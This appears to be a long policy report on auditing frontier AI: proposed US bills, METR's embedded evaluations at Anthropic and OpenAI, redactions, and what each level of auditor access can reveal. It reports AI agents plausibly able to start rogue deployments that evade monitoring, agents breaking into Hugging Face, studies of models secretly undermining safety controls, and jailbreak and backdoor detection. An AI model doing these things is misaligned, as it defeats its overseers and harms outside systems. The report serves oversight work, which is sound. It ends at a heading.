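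*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals Congress is considering that would be binding. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |
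| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in July 2026, separated two questions that are often confused in audits. Large developers would have hired an auditor each year to check that they followed their own safety framework. The largest would also have needed a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. Suppose a company promises to ask its model 50 questions about making pathogens before each release. The auditor would check that the company asked them, and the verification organisation would judge whether 50 questions could reveal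 the danger.

That version also gave verifiers a reason to report faults, even if doing so displeased a client. A verifier could lose its licence, and with it its whole business, if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer had failed to carry out.

The July bill's standard was much harder to apply. It treated protection as acceptable if it was enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests, because each would have had to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small and unknown chance that the model would help someone commit a mass killing.

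Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would work for the government, which would avoid the problem of companies paying for a favourable opinion. They would test models before internal use and before public release, while there is still time to prevent harm. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The government would also have to compete for staff with AI companies, which can pay far more.

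### Should audits be mandatory?

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for mandatory, independent audits. Their argument is strongest for companies with the most to hide, which have the most reason to refuse a voluntary audit. A legal duty also keeps companies that want scrutiny from losing time to competitors that don't.

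Opponents worry about the cost. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Cost is a weak objection for the companies covered in Illinois, because a $5 million audit would take less than 1% of the revenue of even the smallest of them. It matters more for Europe's high-risk systems, many of which come from small vendors. The shortage of qualified people is a more serious problem than cost for the Illinois companies, because the specialists who would check past paperwork are often the ones who could be testing upcoming models.

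A second objection is that auditors have no settled standards to apply. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical rules in the law because AI changes too quickly for such rules. This is sensible, but it leaves the difficult decisions to the office that grants the licences. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the July bill did little to set that office up. If the office is weak, developers could choose whichever verifier asks the least of them.

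Legislators can require some audits before standards are complete. An auditor can already establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, ran them before release, and tested the version it later sold, because these are questions of fact. Illinois will require auditors to check such promises if a company's framework includes them.

Companies also reasonably fear leaks, because nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. This is a reason to keep the weights on the company's own computers during an audit. Many audits don't need the weights. For example, an auditor checking whether managers approved a release before the safety tests were finished needs emails and dated records.

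The risk of false comfort is harder to remove. A developer that commits to very little in its framework can pass an Illinois audit more easily than one that sets itself strict limits, yet readers may take both results to mean that the models are safe. A company could also weaken its framework before an audit, although it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The published summary would mislead fewer people if it listed the company's commitments alongside the auditor's verdict.

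## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Illinois won't require audits of the largest AI developers until 2028. In the meantime, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let some outsiders work inside their companies, with access to internal systems and staff. These embedded evaluators have no legal right to be there, and their access depends on what each company agrees to. Each company also has a redaction right, the power to remove information from a report before publication.

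METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has done much of this work. When it reviewed an early Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. A year later, its staff had their own workspace at Anthropic.

### A pilot with four companies

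In February 2026, METR began a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in May it published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report concerns AI agents, which can carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, with little supervision. METR assessed whether the agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment could start before a company releases a model, so METR designed an assessment that it could repeat at regular intervals instead of waiting for each release.

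Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw "chains of thought", the text a model writes as it works through a problem. At METR's request, the companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

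METR concluded that between February 16 and March 16, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected this limitation to weaken substantially within months as the models improved.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, although METR had to submit some earlier evaluations for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

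But a company could leave the pilot at any time before it approved information for the report, and METR would not tell the public that it had left, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. A company with a damaging private report would have had the most reason to leave, much as employers with poor impact ratios had a reason to decide that New York's hiring law didn't cover them.

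A company could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it acknowledges was subjective. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without notice.

METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the pressure to stay on good terms with developers, which Brundage and colleagues described, affected its work. Partly for this reason, it offered the silent exit, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its main question. Any careful auditor would omit weak claims, but the lack of comparisons hurts regulators and customers who want to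 know which company takes the most care.

### The September pledges

Over the summer, details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said that Anthropic was committing to the plan immediately. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

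The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the nonbinding agreement that six companies signed the same month, is less demanding. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could plausibly satisfy that by hiring a group to run a few tests from outside.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require certain redactions but can't veto publication, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious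 actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead study the confidential material and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they could share.

Anthropic's evaluators are funded in different ways. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to models and tokens, the units in which they bill for model use. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months (*Updates*). By contrast, Anthropic pays Accenture, the consultancy that helped build Rotterdam's welfare fraud model, to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is so large that it may not need any one client, but it still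 has a reason to want the next contract.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even an unpaid METR cannot do what Amodei proposed, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works out of a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

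Gyges is right about authority, because a bank supervisor gets its powers from the law, while METR is inside Anthropic by invitation. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would also get their powers from the law. The evidence that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it is weaker, because METR has publicly disputed parts of two of the company's risk reports. METR could still be softer on Anthropic than an evaluator with no ties to the company would be, and readers can't measure that.

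### What the agreements allow

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four work within limits set for their assignments. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six from Apollo Research; OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends |
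| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | "Employee-like", including some internal tools | Selected models, data and records, depending on the assignment |
| Payment | None, but free tokens | None for METR or Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can seek redactions of confidential information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
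| Publication delay | No veto; terms on delay unclear | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Disputes | Unclear | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee |
| Right to describe limits | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions; Transluce will also report refused requests for access |

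Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers' intentions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes its plan to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods meant to keep them, or their successors, safe and under control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims that Apollo Research will assess: training did not encourage this behaviour, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and their reasoning would reveal it. These claims are specific enough to serve as audit criteria, because an investigator can look for training data that rewarded the behaviour, or for an attempt in the records of internal use, and a single clear case would disprove a claim.

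METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. METR can test versions of the model saved at different points in training, read records of what the model did, and set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover the company's monitoring.

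Goodfire specialises in analysing the computations inside AI models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, but Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Goodfire is mainly contributing expertise rather than judging the developer's claims. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

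Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed terms. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation. They can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also study selected tests, many records of earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

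Transluce controls the wording of its report, but it can't publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that a test missed deception in an unreleased model but worked on every released one, the public report could describe only the successes. This is a serious gap, because METR's pilot was about the risks that arise while a model is still internal.

The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access and redactions. Accountants also report obstruction by managers to the people who oversee those managers. The committee is independent of OpenAI's executives but not of the wider organisation, so appealing to it is a stronger safeguard than appealing to management but a weaker one than appealing to a regulator.

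### What employees can tell an assessor

Apollo Research is not allowed to publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that the company skipped a planned test to meet a deadline. Apollo Research could check whether the test's results are missing or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the account without independent evidence.

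The rule makes sense because one employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it also gives the company control over the evidence that is hardest to get from documents, because managers don't always record why they skipped a test. An alternative is to let the assessor publish the engineer's claim without naming the engineer, label it as unconfirmed, and include OpenAI's reply beside it.

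OpenAI's other restriction on Apollo Research is that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on a pre-approved list. This may discourage an engineer with a complaint about management from speaking to them.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls far short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors had very narrow assignments and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx also pointed out that none of the groups could read the company's internal Slack messages. Interviews help because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

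OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

The critics are right about the promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The absence of standards is a fair reason to start with a small pilot, but there were no standards in September either, when Altman made the promise. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz accepts that the programme may well satisfy the Accord, and he welcomes the work because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

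OpenAI also deserves some credit for letting its assessors publish the restrictions, which made the criticism possible. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### How quickly is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's work at Anthropic has produced the most detailed public result so far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research and development. This matters for safety because AI that helps build better AI could leave people less time to find and fix problems.

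METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Their combined effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed employee surveys, as well as internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, headcount, and how employees used AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

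METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a checkable result, such as fixing a program so that it passes a test. METR said its uncertainty was high and that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Much of the numerical evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly that score had risen in two periods:

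speed-up = rate of increase since October 2025 ÷ rate of increase before October 2025

METR's main estimate from the index was a speed-up of 1.9, which would mean that Anthropic made about as much progress in 12 months as it previously made in 23. To use invented numbers, the speed-up would be 1.9 if the score had risen by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the following year. The estimate depends a good deal on how one analyses the data, as the table shows.

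| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, possibly near 1.3 or 3 | About 24, possibly near 16 or 36 |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |

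METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower estimate in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which could exaggerate the later speed-up. Or its competitors may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which could make Anthropic's progress look smaller than it is when compared with theirs. The speed-up would be nearer 1.4 if the first explanation is right and closer to 1.9 if the second is.

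METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, an estimate it calls substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

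An Associated Press story published by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), said METR had found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. This summarises METR's main estimate fairly but omits its restriction to well-specified tasks. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work such as choosing which research to pursue.

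According to NPR, METR's report prompted concern about how close leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field have called for new regulation.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on it.

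Anthropic's reason for removing passages is plausible. If it published internal data showing which uses of AI had saved its researchers the most time, competitors could copy those uses, and faster competitors would add to the risk that METR was studying. But withholding the data also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers can't judge whether the company removed more than it needed to without seeing the missing passages.

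METR's main remedy is a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. METR found some of these redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to protect. Readers can therefore learn roughly what kinds of evidence are missing, which is much more useful than an unexplained redaction, but they can't weigh that evidence themselves.

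The redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem in one respect, because other specialists might reach a different conclusion from METR's if they could see the evidence.

Redactions limit only what readers can check, whereas limits on METR's access weaken the basis for its conclusions. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, so "employee-like" access did not mean that METR could look at anything it wanted. However, most of the eleven weeks came before Anthropic's October announcement, and later assessments may go further.

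Anthropic also had little reason to suppress the headline finding of rapid acceleration, which supported its chief executive's public position. Amodei had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a better test of METR's independence, because in them METR had to judge the company's own claims.

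### What METR added to Anthropic's risk reports

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it considers those dangers acceptable. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to support it.

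Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, question framing and limited choice of answers, and cited earlier research on how hard it is to get well-judged answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that can change a reader's impression of a survey this small. An outsider with only the published summary could not have noticed it.

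METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, but AI might add to the danger long before then by speeding research up substantially. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published both its original review and an updated one so readers could see what had changed.

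By August, Anthropic was addressing acceleration directly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of that month's Risk Report with the private version that METR read.

| Source | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research |
|---|---|
| Public Risk Report | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private Risk Report | Central estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, though it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2 |
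| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97, according to one leading indicator |

The public statement accurately reflected Anthropic's best guess of 1.97, which is below 2. But readers could easily have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was comfortably below 2, when its own staff thought they might already have passed it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording would not have revealed anything about Anthropic's methods, so confidentiality is a weak reason for omitting the uncertainty.

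The difference also affected METR's judgement of the risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside its November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. But a company that favors the reassuring interpretation when it is uncertain may respond to the warning late.

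This case partly supports a concern raised by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that evidence could clearly confirm or refute, and because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The claim "Not yet by a factor of 2" was specific enough for METR to check, but even with the private figures and months of work, METR could say only that crossing the threshold was plausible.

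### A review under the older terms

On October 20, five days after Anthropic announced employee-like access, METR published another review that it had conducted under earlier terms. It covers a different section of the August Risk Report, on models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the work began before the announcement. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact any part of their review or veto its publication.

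Anthropic made no redactions. After the company commented, Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording and improved part of their method, but did not change their conclusions. The review written under the stricter agreement was therefore published intact, while the November assessment, which was based on much deeper access, lost most of its best evidence. The difference is probably due more to the amount of sensitive material than to the terms, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single document in what they describe as a relatively lightweight review, and so had less confidential information to reveal.

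The veto was still a potential harm, even though Anthropic did not use it. Readers of a redacted report can at least be told that something is missing. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, it would not have been published, and the public might never have learned that METR had written it.

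## What each level of access can establish

A customer with a chatbot account, the reporters who ran Rotterdam's welfare model and the METR staff inside Anthropic had very different access to the systems they examined, so they could support different claims about those systems.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) started much of the current argument about access. It argues that auditors who can only query a system will miss serious faults, and that a rigorous audit also needs white-box access and "outside-the-box" access to the developer's data, code, documents and internal test results. Later research supports much of this but suggests that deeper access matters a great deal for some questions and hardly at all for others.

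The table gives invented examples of claims at each level.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | "On June 3 the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose" | "It does this in one conversation in 500" |
| Dedicated query access | "Version 4.1 advanced fewer older applicants in our tests" | "Nobody can trick version 4.1 into a high score" |
| Outputs with logs and reasoning traces | "The agent deleted the file before it asked permission" | "It deleted the file for the reason it gave" |
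| White-box access | "A little extra training brought back an ability the developer had tried to remove" | "The model never lies" |
| Training data, records and staff | "Managers approved the release before the safety tests were finished" | "The company has no models it hasn't told us about" |

An auditor may have one kind of access without the others. For example, an auditor who reads every email about a release but never queries the model doesn't know how the model behaves.

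### The public product

A tester with an ordinary account has the advantage of testing what other customers get, including the filters and hidden instructions around the model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests. One well-documented failure is also enough to disprove a company's claim that its chatbot never recommends a dose.

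The safest conclusion from testing a product through a customer account is that it gave a particular answer on a particular day. The tester can't tell whether the model, a filter or the company's instructions caused a failure, and usually can't tell how common the failure is. People who post screenshots choose the strangest answers, and the company may limit how many questions an account can ask or give different customers different versions.

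### Dedicated query access

Dedicated query access gives the auditor a direct connection to a named version of the model. The auditor can send it thousands of inputs, which matters because small samples are unreliable. Some developers also provide versions with the safeguards switched off.

Suppose a hiring tool advances 30% of younger applicants and 24% of older ones. The impact ratio is 0.80, exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule. An auditor who wants to detect this gap might accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of finding the gap if it is real (80% power). The values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula correspond to those two choices:

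applicants per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 855

A slightly more exact formula gives about 860. With only 100 applicants per group, the auditor would detect the gap about 16% of the time, so failing to find one would be very weak evidence that none exists. To detect a smaller gap, such as 30% versus 27%, the auditor would need about 3,550 applicants per group.

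An auditor who writes the test applications needs fewer of them. Suppose the auditor submits each application twice, changing only the age, and 6% of the applicants lose their place because of the change while none gain one. About 130 pairs would then be enough for the same error rates. But this test measures only the effect of age itself, so it would miss a tool that puts older people at a disadvantage by preferring recent graduates.

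Safety tests usually look for rarer failures, and often find none. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 3,000 questions about medicines and gets no dangerous answers. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from a short calculation:

(1 − failure rate)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so the failure rate ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

If a system gave dangerous answers to 0.1% of a certain kind of question, an auditor who asked 3,000 of them would see no dangerous answers only about 5% of the time. A higher rate would make that even less likely. An auditor who sees none can therefore report that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. If people ask a million such questions a day, this still allows for as many as 1,000 dangerous answers a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million answers with no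 dangerous ones among them.

The limit of 0.1% also applies only to cases like those in the test, and only if the trials are independent. Thirty questions reworded 100 times each provide much less information than 3,000 separate questions, and a test in English provides little evidence about answers in Polish. Testing provides even less evidence about deliberate attacks, because an attacker keeps trying until something works instead of choosing questions at random. Casper and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour).

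*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that black-box results depend on how the evaluator draws out a model's abilities. If a model fails to write a working cyberattack, the model may be weak, or the evaluator may have given it poor instructions. Brundage and colleagues accept that a few weeks of query access can reveal dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, but not those that take more skill to bring out.

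The best argument for black-box audits is that they examine what the system does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the same method works on any kind of model and carries less risk than handing over the internals. It leaves open when an auditor needs more access. An auditor measuring selection rates may never need more, as long as they can send enough applications.

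### Logs and reasoning traces

Logs let an auditor examine real cases as well as tests. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists the useful records: the prompts and hidden instructions in force, the documents the system retrieved, and the actions it took with other software. An auditor can use these to establish the order of events and often how many people a fault affected.

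The paper calls this "grey-box" access. Casper and colleagues use the same term for partial access to a model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. If a report describes the access only as "grey-box", readers can't tell whether the auditor saw last month's conversations or numbers from inside the model.

Reasoning traces, or chains of thought, can help an auditor identify a motive. If an agent writes that it will hide an error and then hides it, the auditor has strong evidence. A harmless trace is much weaker evidence, because a model's explanation of its answer may not match the process that produced it. The auditor also needs complete logs, which the auditee usually keeps.

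After an incident, investigators may also need to run the model again. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they couldn't test whether it would do the same thing again. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

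### Inside the model

White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently. They can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to find inputs that cause failures. Some of these inputs look like gibberish, so a person writing test questions would be very unlikely to think of them. Auditors can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability returns. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

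Auditors with only query access can reproduce some of the work that access to a model's weights allows. For example, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using models with public weights, then tried them on the closed models. This approach helps only when the models share a weakness.

Access to a model's internals can also support a claim that something is absent, which is very hard to do with queries. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tell conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. If nobody can work out a user's politics from the model's internal activity, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to suit those politics. This result would be stronger evidence than a few hundred unbiased conversations, although the methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

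Goyal and colleagues measured how much this access helps auditors. They simulated auditors with small neural networks called probes, and varied how far into a model each probe had access, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Two of their three tasks used thousands of small models that the researchers had trained, and the third used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Detection scores range from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect).

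| Question for the auditor | Gain from deeper access | Gain from more queries |
|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups? | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10, for larger probes |
| Did a reported answer really come from the stated input? | Score rose from 0.50 to roughly 0.69 on average | None with outputs alone; otherwise useful up to about 100 queries per model |
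| Is a language model's reply a lie? | First layer of internals added 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Score rose by 0.17 without internals and 0.06 with them |

The result for group differences makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, which the auditor can already see. Regulators who want to know whether a hiring tool favours men should therefore ask for more data before asking for its weights. More data won't help, though, if they doubt that the company is reporting the tool's real answers.

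The lie detectors did very well on the kind of lie they had learned from, averaging 0.99 with the most data and access, but their average fell to 0.67 on other kinds. In one of those kinds, a model changed its answer after a user revealed a harmful purpose. The detectors scored close to 0.5 on two models there, and extra data or access sometimes made detection worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect the probes had learned details specific to the original lies. An auditor with full access could therefore report that a detector found no lies of a certain kind, but not that the model is honest.

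These experiments tested particular probes, and a better method might reveal more with the same access. The small models also had only five inputs each, so the results may not apply to a commercial hiring tool.

### Training data, records and staff

Auditors can use training data to help explain skewed results and to find problems in the data itself. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and abusive material nobody had noticed. The data can't show what the finished model does, because later training may have removed a problem or added one.

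Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which teams tried to find a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team with only query access did not. Because the successful team had both, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

Records and interviews are the only good evidence for claims about the company's conduct. Querying the system won't show whether managers ignored a warning or published only their best test results. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors given several months, access to internal documents and interviews across departments could detect careless safety work and selective reporting. They would still have to assume that the areas they sampled were typical and that the company wasn't actively deceiving them.

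To rule out a secret training run, auditors would also need to account for the company's computing power. If the chips could have done far more work than the records show, someone has to explain the difference. Brundage and colleagues doubted in January 2026 that anyone could yet do this reliably.

They also estimated costs, but called the estimates very uncertain. A short audit based mainly on query access might cost $300,000 to $600,000. One with partial internal access, documents and interviews might cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight with full access could cost several million dollars a year. A town has no reason to spend that much on auditing a chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection, but the makers of the most capable models can easily afford it.

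### Is it the same model?

An auditor may test one model while customers use another, and the difference may not be visible. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 with a measure that reduced performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* reports that Anthropic changed its approach after public objections. When a filter now catches a question about developing advanced language models, Fable visibly passes it to another model, Opus 4.8.

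An outsider who measured Fable's skill at AI research under the original arrangement could have recorded a score that was too low without knowing why. Anthropic had a system that could weaken answers without retraining the model, so checking the model's name or training date would not have revealed the change.

Updates create a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lose its status when one of them changes significantly. Auditors could review slow-changing matters such as management every year, with an extra review after a new release or serious incident. Automated tests would check for smaller changes between reviews.

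No settled standard exists for deciding which changes to a system are significant enough to require a new audit. A full audit after every minor update would cost too much. A cheaper option is to rerun a fixed set of private tests after each update and call the auditor back if the results move by more than an agreed amount. This would catch a general decline but might miss a new fault that the tests don't cover.

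### When a model recognises a test

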